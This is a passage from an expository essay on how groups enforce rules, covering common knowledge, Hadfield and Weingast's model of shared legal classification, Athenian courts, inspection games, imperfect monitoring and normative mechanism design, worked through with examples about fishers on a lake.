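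### Whether anyone has common knowledge

The game theorist Ken Binmore doubts that conventions depend on common knowledge. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008), he argues that almost nothing could become common knowledge in a large society on Aumann's definition, yet large societies have many conventions. He attributes Rubinstein's result to the unnecessary simplifying assumption that the machines send the confirmations whether or not the players want them to.

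In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people probably never have common knowledge, or even an approximation to it. To apply his argument to the lake, suppose two households watch a third haul in a net that looks about 10 metres long to each of them. For all the first household knows, the net looks 9.9 metres long to the second. If it does, then for all the second knows, it looks 9.8 metres long to the first. After about 90 such steps the length reaches 1 metre, so it isn't common knowledge that the net is longer than a metre, although anyone can see that it is.

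Lederman also offers a different answer to Rubinstein's puzzle in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2018), where he argues that the households can coordinate because it is not common knowledge that both are rational. If South allows for some chance that North will shun the violator without doing the calculation, the chain of reasoning can fail at an early step.

These objections damage a model that needs the full infinite hierarchy. They do less damage to the prediction that punishers act together more often after a public ruling than after private visits, because the prediction depends only on how likely each household thinks it is that enough others will join in. As Binmore suggests, habit can give households that confidence when the rule is old. Habit helps less with the funeral net, which the village has never had to judge.

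### Two buyers, one seller and a public classification

Most models of collective punishment avoid these difficulties by assuming that everyone recognises cheating when they see it. Hadfield and Weingast drop that assumption in their model of two buyers and a seller. Each buyer has his own way of judging whether a delivery was wrongful, based on his circumstances and plans, and neither the other buyer nor the seller can predict his judgment with reasonable effort. A manufacturer that keeps no stock may consider a delivery two days late a serious breach, while everyone else in the trade considers it trivial.

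They add an institution that publicly classifies deliveries but has no power to punish anyone. They call its system of reasoning a common logic, and their examples range from village customs as stated by the elders to the Archbishop of Hamburg and the United States Supreme Court. A more general term for anything that gives a group a single shared answer is "classification institution". In the model, everyone can consult the common logic free of charge and expects its answers to stay the same.

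In each period, every buyer pays a price P in advance for a good that he values at V. Delivering properly costs the seller c. With probability θ, the seller can save that cost by delivering something that the buyer would judge wrongful and that is worthless to him. A buyer can respond by boycotting the seller for one period. Let V = 10, P = 8, c = 4.5, θ = 0.15 and the discount factor δ = 0.9. The seller's profits over two periods are then as follows.

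| What happens | Seller's profit | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| He is honest with both buyers | 2(P − c)(1 + δ) | 13.30 |
| He cheats one, and only that buyer boycotts him | P + (P − c)(1 + δ) | 14.65 |
| He cheats one, and both boycott him | P + (P − c) | 11.50 |

One boycotter is enough to deter him if the first line is larger than the second. That requires (P − c)(1 + δ) > P, which simplifies to

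c < δP/(1 + δ) = 7.2/1.9 = 3.79.

Two boycotters are enough if the first line is larger than the third, which simplifies to

c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ) = 14.4/2.8 = 5.14.

The seller's cost of 4.5 lies between 3.79 and 5.14, so a boycott deters him only if both buyers join. If his cost were below 3.79, each buyer could deter him by boycotting alone, and the buyers would need no common logic. If it were above 5.14, even a joint boycott of one period would not deter him.

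A buyer loses by boycotting a seller, because buying is worthwhile even from a seller who cheats whenever he can. The buyer then receives a good worth 10 in 85 per cent of periods and pays 8 in every period, for an average gain of (1 − θ)V − P = 0.5 per period. He would gain 2 per period if the seller never cheated him.

A buyer recovers more of that difference the more closely the common logic matches his own judgment. Let r be the chance that a delivery he judges wrongful is also wrongful under the common logic. If the seller avoids every delivery that is wrongful under the common logic, the buyer is cheated only in the cases it misses, and his payoff per period rises to 0.5 + rθV, or 0.5 + 1.5r.

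### Starting a boycott and joining one

Suppose the seller has just cheated someone. In period 1 buyer A boycotts him and announces the common logic under which the delivery was wrongful. In period 2 A boycotts again, and buyer B decides whether to join. If B joins, everyone expects both buyers to boycott the seller after any later violation of the common logic, which deters him from period 3 onward.

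B gives up one period's trade by joining. He gets nothing in period 2 and 0.5 + 1.5r in every period after that, which is worth 9(0.5 + 1.5r) in period 2, because 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on add up to 9. If he stays out he gets 0.5 in every period, including the present one, which is worth 5. He therefore joins if

9(0.5 + 1.5r) ≥ 5, or r ≥ 0.037.

The common logic has to agree with B about only 3.7 per cent of the deliveries that he judges wrongful. In general the condition is

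r ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

A needs a better match, because he gives up two periods' trade and cannot be sure that B will follow. Let p be the chance that he gives B of joining. If B stays out, A goes back to earning 0.5 from period 3. The payoffs from period 3 onwards have a total weight of 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on, or 8.1, so A starts the boycott if

8.1(0.5 + 1.5pr) ≥ 5, or r ≥ 0.078/p.

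With p at 0.5, the match has to be at least 15.6 per cent. The general condition is

r ≥ (1/p) × [(1 − δ²)/δ²] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

These figures are low because of the numbers chosen. A buyer whom the seller often cheats loses little by staying away and gains a lot from deterrence. If the seller has fewer opportunities to cheat, the buyer loses more by staying away and gains less from deterrence.

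| Chance of an opportunity to cheat | Payoff per period without deterrence | Match B needs to join | Match A needs to start, if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 33.3% | Over 100%, so impossible |

In the last case deterrence would still benefit both buyers, and B would readily join a boycott. But A would never start one, because he would lose more from two periods without trade than he can expect to gain back. A group may therefore find it harder to establish a shared classification when wrongs are rare than when they are common, unless someone is especially confident that the others will follow.

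### Why a buyer punishes a wrong done to someone else

Suppose the arrangement is working, and then the seller makes a mistake and cheats A. B has lost nothing, does not care what happens to A, and gives up a trade worth 0.5 if he boycotts. Hadfield and Weingast's explanation is that B boycotts because of what the others would conclude if he kept buying.

A buyer's judgments can change over time, so nobody can be certain that the common logic still suits B. A and the seller conclude that it does if he boycotts. If he keeps buying, they conclude that it no longer does and stop expecting joint boycotts, which leaves the seller free to cheat both buyers again. By boycotting now, B keeps an extra 1.5r in every later period. If his judgments match the common logic half the time, that is worth 9 × 0.75 = 6.75, compared with the 0.5 he gives up.

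Punishment is therefore a form of self-protection, and it works even if the punisher neither dislikes unfairness nor feels loyal to A. Models of law as a focal point, which Hadfield and Weingast associate with the legal scholar Richard McAdams and the economist Roger Myerson, assume instead that people already want to do whatever the others do. Drivers choosing a side of the road are an example, and the law only has to announce which side. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who knew that the other was boycotting would still prefer to keep trading if the others would infer nothing from it. The buyers therefore need a reason to accept the loss of trade as well as a common classification of violations.

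The threat can still deter the seller when it is uncertain whether the buyers support the common logic. If each buyer has independently stopped supporting it with probability ε, the seller is deterred as long as 2δ(1 − ε)(P − c) ≥ c. With the numbers above, this holds if ε is below about 29 per cent.

A more fragile assumption is that one missed boycott proves a buyer has stopped supporting the common logic. This holds only if both buyers read that logic in the same way. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B has stopped supporting it. If the classification is unmistakable, a missed boycott raises A's estimate to 100 per cent. If B misreads the rules in one case out of ten, the first missed boycott raises it only to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 84 per cent. B would then lose less credibility by missing a boycott, so he has less reason to join one, and the buyers would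 need more boycotts to learn whether they both still support the common logic. Hadfield and Weingast expect that a group can tolerate only limited ambiguity, but they do not work out how much.

### From boycotts to the features of law

In 1964, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed features that make rules into law, including generality, clarity, stability and publicity. The usual explanation is that people cannot follow rules they cannot find, understand or rely on. Hadfield and Weingast argue that people who enforce rules voluntarily need some of the same features, for different reasons.

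Generality follows most directly, even though neither buyer values equal treatment for its own sake. The common logic has to cover deliveries to both A and B, because if it protected only A, r would be zero for B and he would never join. A also knows little about B's business, so he does better to propose broad rules, which are more likely to fit circumstances he can't foresee.

The buyers also need the rules to stay stable for longer than the seller does. The seller only has to know which deliveries will provoke a boycott in the next period, while a buyer who boycotts takes a loss now for protection in later periods. If there were a 20 per cent chance in each period that the institution would change its rules so much that they no longer fitted either buyer, B would need a match of 13 per cent to join, up from 3.7, and A would need 68 per cent to start, up from 15.6.

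Openness matters because of buyers like the manufacturer that keeps no stock. An institution that only consulted a list of past violations would go on treating a two-day delay as harmless. If the manufacturer can explain why the delay breached its contract, it has more reason to expect the common logic to support its complaint when something goes wrong. It can also keep its plans private until then.

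Hadfield and Weingast call a classification impersonal if it does not depend on who applies the rules. If A offered his own judgment as the standard, the others could not predict it, and he would have an interest in the result. Having a single wise person decide every case would be slow in a large market, and traders would have to reveal business secrets. The rules may be complicated enough to need lawyers, as long as there is a recognised way to settle on one answer. Hadfield and Weingast see this need for a single answer as a reason established legal systems usually have a single supreme court.

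Some of these results follow more firmly than others. Stability and public access are assumptions of the model, and the calculation shows what they are useful for. The need to cover both buyers follows from the conditions on r. Openness and impersonality come from informal reasoning about larger and more varied markets, and Hadfield and Weingast present them partly as conjectures. The proof shows that a clear and unique classification is sufficient for deterrence in this setting, but not whether a vaguer one would also be sufficient.

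### What the model leaves out

In many repeated games, people punish because others would punish them if they did not. The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast built this kind of strategy into their 1990 model of medieval merchants. Hadfield and Weingast rule out such strategies "on principle", because it is hard to explain why anyone would follow them except that everyone else does. They add that buyers who judge privately have no shared way to tell when such a punishment is due.

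The second reason is much weaker once a common logic exists, because the institution could classify a missed boycott as a violation. The exclusion also affects the conclusions, because if A could make B suffer for failing to join, B might support rules that protected only A, and generality would no longer follow. The argument for legal attributes therefore holds where people join in punishment because the rules benefit them, but is weaker where they join because they fear the other punishers.

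Even within the model, generality can be minimal. The common logic has to address B's interests, but with the first set of numbers he will support one that recognises only one in twenty-five of the wrongs he complains of.

The model gives no protection to someone whose help isn't needed to enforce the rules. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a peasant as a third buyer alongside two elite buyers whose joint boycott is enough to deter the seller. The elite buyers would lose nothing by adopting rules that count a delivery as wrongful only if the victim is one of them. The peasant gains protection if his help becomes necessary, for instance if the seller will meet only two of the three buyers in the next period and nobody can predict which two. The model therefore derives protection for potential enforcers, which is narrower than equality before the law.

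When there are only two buyers and punishment requires both, neither can leave it to the other. In a village where any three of nine neighbours are enough to punish a violation, a household might stay at home and hope that the others would not infer much from its absence. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture, without proving it, that deterrence could survive if only a few people are in a position to punish each violation, so that every absence is noticeable. The model also leaves out false complaints. A buyer who could provoke a boycott over a delivery he privately thought acceptable could use the threat to extract money from the seller.

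The model also doesn't explain where the common logic comes from. A picks one and announces it, and his estimate of B's response is just a number, p. Suppose one candidate logic matches A's judgment in 90 per cent of cases and B's in 20 per cent, while another matches A's in 20 per cent and B's in 90 per cent. Either buyer could start a boycott under either logic, and the other would join. The model gives no reason to expect them to use one logic rather than the other. If nobody expects anyone to boycott, cheating continues as before.

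### Whether such accounts are too flexible

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson makes a general version of this complaint in *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017), a review of McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* and Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law* (both 2015). He accepts that game theory can show how officials and citizens might comply with law out of broad self-interest, and that some methodological views require this kind of explanation. But he argues that such accounts cannot explain how actual legal systems emerge and change, or why their institutions take such different forms. In his view, game theory in general cannot predict the size and shape of cooperative equilibria.

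Hadfield and Weingast's model restricts the possible rules more than an account in which law just announces one of several possible equilibria. It rules out a common logic that ignores a buyer whose help is needed, or one that changes too often. But it still allows a very large range of rules. With the first set of numbers, any common logic that agrees with A in 16 per cent of cases and with B in 4 per cent would work, so a merchants' guild, a religious court or a council of elders could supply one.

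In *The Problem of Social Order* (2018), her contribution to the same symposium, Hadfield praises the two books' treatment of coordination and coercion but raises a different objection, that both concentrate on rules that governments make and enforce. In *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?*, she and Weingast likewise argue that a legal order needs a central classification of conduct but not necessarily a central enforcer. This view lets more systems count as legal, but it doesn't explain why a group ends up with a particular one.

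In their 2014 review of the literature, Hadfield and Weingast describe the rule of law as a property of an equilibrium that arises from institutions, beliefs and behaviour together. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how to build such an equilibrium where none exists, even though they criticise other scholars for neglecting that question. The model is more useful for diagnosing an existing arrangement. If people have stopped punishing violations, the model gives reasons to check whether the rules still serve them, whether they can predict the rulings and whether they still expect one another to act.

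They also suspect that a regime relying entirely on central force could not sustain the rule of law, because it would not need ordinary people's help and could ignore their interests. The model contains no state, so it provides little support for this claim. A government might also have other reasons to keep its laws general and public, such as elections or the need to direct its own officials.

### Ancient Athens

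Federica Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast applied the model to democratic Athens in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015). Athens was stable and prosperous for long periods without extensive central enforcement. They argue that its institutions gave citizens common knowledge of what counted as wrongful and reasons to help enforce the rules.

The city had no public prosecution service. Any citizen could bring a case for many offences against the public, and victims generally had to bring their own private suits. Juries of several hundred citizens, drawn by lot, heard both sides and voted immediately. The winner of a private suit usually had to collect the award himself, if necessary by seizing the loser's property, so he depended on his neighbours to accept that he was entitled to it. After the civil war of 404–403 BC, the restored democracy revised its laws, put them on public display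 and forbade officials to apply unwritten ones.

Several features fit the model well. Written laws and open trials made classifications public. Litigants argued their own cases, so they could bring in circumstances that lawmakers had not foreseen. Large juries chosen by lot were hard to bribe and reflected the views of the citizens whose cooperation the system needed.

Clarity is harder to find in the Athenian courts. Juries gave no reasons for their verdicts, and the law against hubris, a serious offence of insulting or degrading another person, did not define it. In *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens* (2006), the historian Adriaan Lanni argues that most juries weighed the litigants' characters and the wider circumstances along with the statute, which made verdicts less predictable. If she is right, Athens maintained order with more ambiguity than Hadfield and Weingast expect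 a group to tolerate. Edward Harris, in *The Rule of Law in Action in Democratic Athens* (2013), argues that juries kept much closer to the statutes, which would fit the model better. But he also argues that officials did much of the enforcing, which would make Athens a weaker example of order without central enforcement.

Athens also offers some evidence for the prediction that rules protect people whose help is needed. In the middle of the fourth century BC, the city opened its procedure for maritime trade disputes to foreigners, who could take their business elsewhere and whose ships it relied on for grain. Women and slaves generally could not bring cases themselves, as the model would predict. The law against hubris is an exception, because it also covered offences against slaves, even though the citizens did not need their help to punish anyone.

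## Detecting violations and setting the penalty

Nets go out at night on the lake, so a household may escape punishment even if every neighbour agrees that netting is a violation. The economist Gary Becker built this chance of escape into a theory of penalties in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. On his account, a fine deters someone who cares only about average payoffs if

chance of detection × size of the fine > gain from the violation.

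A household that gains 2 by netting and faces a fine of 10 will hold back if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. With a fine of 20, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. Patrols cost money and a larger fine costs little more to collect, so the cheapest way to deter netting seems to be very large fines and very few patrols.

Large fines have practical limits. A household whose boat and nets are worth 15 can't pay 20, and if it would lose everything for one net, it has no reason to stop at one. Attitudes to risk also matter, because people who dislike risk fear a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 more than a 20 per cent chance of losing 10. Becker noted, however, that people with experience of the courts thought offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which in his model implies that offenders like risk.

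### When the inspector also chooses

Becker's rule treats the chance of detection as a fixed number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that the police respond to what people do. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

Suppose the village has a warden. An inspection costs him 1, and catching a violator is worth 4 to him.

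| | Warden inspects | Warden stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Household sets nets | Household −8, warden 3 | Household 2, warden 0 |
| Household keeps nets ashore | Household 0, warden −1 | Household 0, warden 0 |

If the warden always inspects, the household stops netting. The warden then has no reason to go out, so the household starts again, and so does he. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which each side makes a definite choice. It has one in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

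- If the warden inspects with probability q, the household is indifferent when 2 − 10q = 0, so q = 0.2.
- If the household nets with probability p, the warden is indifferent when 4p − 1 = 0, so p = 0.25.

Doubling the fine changes the household's condition to 2 − 20q = 0, so inspections fall to 10 per cent. The warden's condition does not contain the fine, so violations stay at 25 per cent. The higher fine deters at first, because at the old inspection rate of 20 per cent a violator expects to pay 4 in fines for a gain of 2. But the warden then finds no nets and inspects less often, and the households resume their violations.

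Tsebelis shows that rewards for good behaviour have the same weakness. If the village pays each household 1 for keeping its nets ashore, inspections fall to 10 per cent and violations again stay at 25 per cent. To reduce violations, the village has to change the warden's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling the value to the warden of catching a violator, cuts violations to 12.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, a manager who raises the penalties for misconduct gets the same amount of misconduct with less supervision.

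### The dispute over penalties

The result holds only under two conditions. First, the fine must be larger than the gain from a violation. A household that gains 2 and risks a fine of only 1 will always net, so raising the fine from 1 to 10 cuts violations from 100 per cent to 25. Second, the warden's reward must not depend on the fine. If he keeps 40 per cent of what he collects, doubling the fine from 10 to 20 raises his reward for catching a violator from 4 to 8, and violations fall by half.

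Two political scientists replied to Tsebelis in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), an exchange with the same main title as Becker's essay. William Bianco argued that the model should reflect the fact that the players meet repeatedly. Peter Ordeshook wanted more than two players and alleged technical errors. At least one of Tsebelis's general claims is indeed false. He claimed that a two-player game with no equilibrium in definite choices has exactly one in random choices. But if the warden owns two identical boats, the game can have infinitely many equilibria, because he can divide the same patrols between the boats in any proportion. This example doesn't undermine Tsebelis's result, but he used the false claim in arguing that the result extends to criminals with many options.

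Tsebelis also argued that players do not need to be clever, because people who simply copy whatever has worked best will reach the same equilibrium. In the standard evolutionary version of the game, however, the two rates circle the equilibrium, and only their long-run averages match it. A village that raises its fine might therefore see years of good behaviour followed by years of bad.

The evidence for the result is weak. Tsebelis relied on a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter but did not show that they have no effect. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. This fits Tsebelis's model, but also Becker's if offenders like risk. Laboratory experiments distinguish the two models better. In *Punishment Deters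 Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker found that heavier punishments affected both inspectors and offenders, whereas Tsebelis's equilibrium predicts a change only among inspectors.

### Committing to a rate of inspection

The fine regains its effect if the village can fix the inspection rate in advance. Suppose the village meeting orders 21 patrols in every 100 nights, draws the dates by lot, keeps them secret and pays the warden a flat wage. A household that nets now expects a payoff of 2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.1, so it doesn't net.

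| | Fine of 10 | Fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Warden decides each night: inspections | 20% | 10% |
| Warden decides each night: violations | 25% | 25% |
| Village commits in advance: inspections | Just over 20% | Just over 10% |
| Village commits in advance: violations | 0% | 0% |

If the village can run only 15 patrols in 100 nights, every household uses nets when the fine is 10 and none does when it is 20, so Becker's rule holds exactly in this case.

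Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir show in their survey *Inspection Games* (2002) that an inspector who can announce an inspection rate and keep to it can bring about full compliance. Tsebelis concluded that letting the inspector move first would change nothing, because if the police inspect more often than the equilibrium rate, the public stops violating and the police then want to cut back. But his argument leaves the police free to cut back, which means they have not committed to a rate.

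Whoever makes the commitment has to care about the fish. A warden who cares only about catches would commit to 19 patrols in 100 nights. Every household would then net, and he would earn an average of 0.19 × 3 = 0.57 a night, whereas he would lose 0.21 under the village's plan. The village also has to check that he patrols, because once nobody nets, every patrol looks like a waste of effort.

### Mistaken accusations

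Real patrols make mistakes. Suppose a patrol inspects 1,000 households, of which 5 per cent are netting. It detects 90 per cent of those that are netting and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of those that are not. On average, it accuses 45 of the 50 violators and 47.5 of the 950 others, so only about 49 per cent of the accused are guilty.

| Households that net | Guilty and accused, per 1,000 | Innocent and accused, per 1,000 | Share of the accused who are guilty |
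|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 225 | 37.5 | 86% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The better deterrence works, the less an accusation proves. If nobody ever nets, every accusation is false.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a household that complies may have to pay anyway. What deters is the difference between the two risks, so the condition becomes

inspection rate × 10 × (0.90 − 0.05) > 2,

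and the village has to inspect 23.5 per cent of the time where 20 was enough before. If it requires two independent witnesses to make the same mistake-prone observation, detection falls to 81 per cent and false accusations fall to 0.25 per cent. About 94 per cent of the accused are then guilty (again if 5 per cent of households net), and the inspection rate has to rise only to 24.8 per cent. The village needs twice as many witnesses, though, and they must neither lie nor copy one another.

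Liu (2018), in *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond*, studied an inspector who has to reach a verdict on evidence that the suspect has tried to conceal, and who convicts if the evidence passes a threshold. Liu found that an inspector who puts more weight on convicting the guilty may, in equilibrium, acquit more of both the guilty and the innocent.

### Punishment without a culprit

Some groups have no warden and see only the results of what their members do. Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled such a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Each firm has agreed to restrict its output and can see the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or just that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below a certain level, the firms give up their restrictions for a fixed number of periods and then resume them.

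In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, but they still start a price war whenever demand falls far enough, because cheating would otherwise be profitable. In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter had found alternating periods of cooperation and price war in an American railway cartel of the 1880s, although the pattern alone does not prove that nobody cheated.

The two fishers on the lake can use the same scheme. As before, each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both net, and if only one nets, that fisher gets 5 and the other gets 0, but these are now averages over good and poor seasons. Neither fisher can see the other's nets, only whether the season's run of fish was good or poor. The run is poor in 10 per cent of seasons if both comply and in 60 per cent if one nets. After a poor run, both net for T seasons and then go back to complying.

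Let L be the value that a fisher loses when a punishment begins. Netting gains him 2 now and raises the chance of punishment by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, he complies if

0.9 × 0.5 × L ≥ 2, or L ≥ 4.44.

A longer punishment increases L, but the fishers also suffer it after bad weather. Let v be the steady payoff per season that would be worth as much to a fisher as the whole scheme. Then

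v = 3 − 0.9 × 0.1 × L and L = (1 − 0.9^T)(v − 1)/(1 − 0.9).

Solving the two equations together gives the following results.

| Length of punishment | L | Does it deter? | v if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seasons | 4.36 | No | – |
| 4 seasons | 5.25 | Yes | 2.53 |
| 10 seasons | 8.21 | Yes | 2.26 |
| For good | 10.53 | Yes | 2.05 |

A punishment of four seasons works best. Even so, the fishers comply for ten seasons on average and then net for four, so they spend 29 per cent of their time punishing each other although neither has cheated. Grim's threat of permanent punishment did no harm when each fisher could see the other's nets, but here it would end their cooperation for good after ten seasons on average.

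Patience does not solve the problem. If the fishers could adjust L to exactly the level that deters, v would be

3 − 2 × 0.1/(0.6 − 0.1) = 2.6,

and the discount factor cancels out of this calculation. The loss of 0.4 depends only on the gain from cheating and the quality of the signal. If bad weather made the run poor in 30 per cent of seasons, L would have to be at least 7.41, but even permanent punishment would give only 5.41. The fishers could not cooperate with this scheme at all.

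Later work found ways to reduce the loss. Deterrence depends on the total loss L, so a harsh punishment can be brief. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986) that the best schemes that treat all firms alike may use very severe punishments and reserve them for the signals that point most strongly to cheating. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), considered signals that also indicate who probably cheated. The suspect can then give part of his catch to the other fisher, so the punishment causes no overall loss. With such signals, sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation. They still punish innocent people, but what those people lose goes to the other players.

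Rare but clear evidence can also be better than frequent vague evidence. *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures* (2023) compares a signal that arrives every period with one that arrives only occasionally but is more informative when it does. Neither signal has to be more informative overall in the usual sense, but the occasional one is at least as useful to patient players. Suppose a bright moon reveals any net on the lake in one season out of twenty. The fishers then never punish by mistake, and if their discount factor is at least 0.952, they can deter netting and keep the full payoff of 3. If they rely on poor runs as evidence instead, they get information every season but a payoff of at most 2.6.

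All these schemes need the fishers to agree on what they saw. Mailath and Morris point out in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* that equilibria are easy to construct when signals are public, because everyone bases the next move on the same history. If one fisher thinks the run was poor and the other thinks it was just about good, one starts netting while the other still complies. They show that when signals are only almost public, players can in general coordinate only if their behaviour depends on a limited number of recent signals. "Net this year if last year's run was poor" meets this condition, so an old disagreement soon stops mattering. A four-season punishment does not, because the fishers also have to agree on when it began.

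### What a monitor can distinguish

Logicians describe imperfect observation without probabilities. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) defines a norm as a set of acceptable histories, and a monitor as a function that maps each actual history to the set of histories the monitor cannot rule out. The monitor reports a violation only if every history in that set violates the norm.

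For example, a watcher on the jetty may see whether a boat goes out but not what gear it carries.

| What the household does | What the watcher considers possible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stays ashore | Staying ashore | Compliance |
| Fishes with lines | Lines or nets | Undecided |
| Sets nets | Lines or nets | Undecided |

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if it reports only real violations, complete if it reports all of them, and sufficient if it does both. The watcher is sound but not complete. Any monitor that never rules out what actually happened is sound, so its weakness leads to silence and not to false accusations. The patrols with a 5 per cent error rate are different, because they sometimes do rule out the truth. (Readers of the paper should note that its "false negative" is what most people call a false alarm.)

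Several weak monitors can be sufficient when combined. Suppose exactly one of two households must keep a lamp lit to guide the boats home. Someone who can see only the northern lamp never knows whether the households are following the rule, and neither does someone who can see only the southern one. If the two watchers combine their observations and keep only the histories that both consider possible, they always know. Bulling and colleagues also describe a narrow stretch of road where cars from one side have priority and two cars must never meet. Three simple monitors each miss some violations there, but together they detect all of them.

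Checking whether a monitor is sufficient is PSPACE-complete. Known methods use memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but their running time may grow exponentially. Choosing a sufficient combination from a list of monitors is in the same complexity class.

### Replacing a rule with one that someone can check

Extra monitors may be too expensive, or there may be nowhere to put them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, therefore weaken the rule so that the existing monitor can check it. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The nearest rule that the camera can check forbids driving at 80. Under this rule, drivers at 70 go unpunished, but drivers at 60 are never wrongly fined.

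In this method, each prohibition has three parts: a condition that starts the ban, the forbidden act, and a deadline that ends the ban. The method adjusts each part in the cautious direction. Suppose the real rule on the lake is "no nets from the start of spawning until it ends", and the watcher knows only the date and the size of each catch.

1. The ban begins on the first date when the fish are certainly spawning.
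2. It forbids only catches that are too large for anyone to have made with lines.
3. It ends on the first date when spawning might be over.

For an obligation, such as bringing fish to a funeral, the watcher accepts anything that might fulfill it and finds a violation only once the deadline has certainly passed.

Alechina and colleagues prove that the resulting rule misses no more violations than any other rule that the monitor can check and that never flags someone who followed the original. Finding this rule can take exponential time, and they show that the problem is computationally hard, so a better algorithm is unlikely to help much.

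The two fishers lost 0.4 a season to false accusations, which a cautious rule avoids completely. But a cautious rule also permits whatever the monitor can't see. A household that learns the details can use a net at the margins of the season or for small catches, just as drivers can settle at 70. A designer can reduce these undetected violations by choosing different equipment. Alechina and colleagues compare a few accurate speed cameras, which enforce the true limit in a few places, with many cheap, imprecise ones, which enforce a looser limit almost everywhere.

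### Designing sanctions around an equilibrium

A designer who can detect violations still has to choose sanctions that change what people do. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules of play that will lead self-interested people to it. Bulling and Dastani, in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, applied the idea to societies of programs in 2011. Their designer writes two kinds of rule:

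- A counts-as rule marks certain states as violations. For instance, a parked car whose driver has not paid counts as a parking violation.
- A sanction rule attaches a consequence to the mark, such as a fine of 50 euros.

The designer also lists the preferences the agents might have and says what behaviour would be acceptable in each case. A set of rules implements that behaviour if every equilibrium of the resulting game is acceptable, whichever of the listed preferences the agents have.

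If each of the two fishers is automatically fined F for netting in a single season on the lake, the payoff from netting becomes 5 − F when only one nets and 1 − F when both do.

| Fine | Netting alone | Both netting | Equilibria in definite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Both net |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | One nets and the other complies |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | Both comply, or one nets and the other complies |
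| 3 | 2 | −2 | Both comply |

With a fine of 1.5, a fisher gains by netting if the other complies but does better to stay ashore if the other nets, so one violates the rule at the other's expense. With a fine of exactly 2, mutual compliance is an equilibrium, but so is the outcome with one violator. Only a fine above 2 makes mutual compliance the sole equilibrium. If detection is uncertain, F is the average fine per violator, so a fine of 10 has to fall on more than 20 per cent of violators, as Becker's rule requires. If the designer thinks some fishers might gain 4 by netting, the average fine has to be above 4.

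Bulling and Dastani admit that their sanctions are very powerful. A sanction rule can change almost any fact about the world, so it can make new moves possible as well as block forbidden ones. For example, the formalism allows the village to put a violator's fish back in the lake simply by decree. Bulling and Dastani suggest limiting which facts sanctions can change.

Enforcement is also automatic, as if a warden always inspected. Adding the warden as another agent exposes a gap in their 2011 definition. The definition considers only fixed plans of action and requires every equilibrium in such plans to be acceptable. The game between the household and the warden has no such equilibrium, so a fine of 10 meets the definition trivially, even though the household uses nets a quarter of the time. A designer has to check separately that an equilibrium exists.

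Finding out which violations and sanctions apply in a given state is quick, but predicting how the agents will respond is much slower. To check one set of rules, a designer has to consider every combination of the agents' plans and establish that it is either acceptable or gives someone a reason to change plan. With ten households and two options in each of five situations, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP at its first level. Deciding whether any suitable set of rules exists adds a search over the rules themselves and is complete for the third level. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, point out that related problems are about equally hard. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case, but a village with a handful of households and one simple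 rule is far from that case.

*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) adds a limited budget for incentives and examines whether a designer can bring about a desired result within it. In the weaker version, the designer succeeds if at least one equilibrium gives that result. By that standard, a fine of exactly 2 would be enough for the lake, although the fishers might still end up with one of them netting and the other getting nothing.

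## Giving members a reason to punish

A village can set the right fine and still have nobody willing to impose it, because each household would rather leave the burden of punishing to its neighbours. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers accept that burden to show that they still support the shared rules, but this works best when there are so few punishers that everyone notices if one doesn't take part. Other theorists have looked for reasons to punish that could hold in a market of strangers, in a village with more punishers than it needs, or in a society with police.

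### Cheating that spreads through a market

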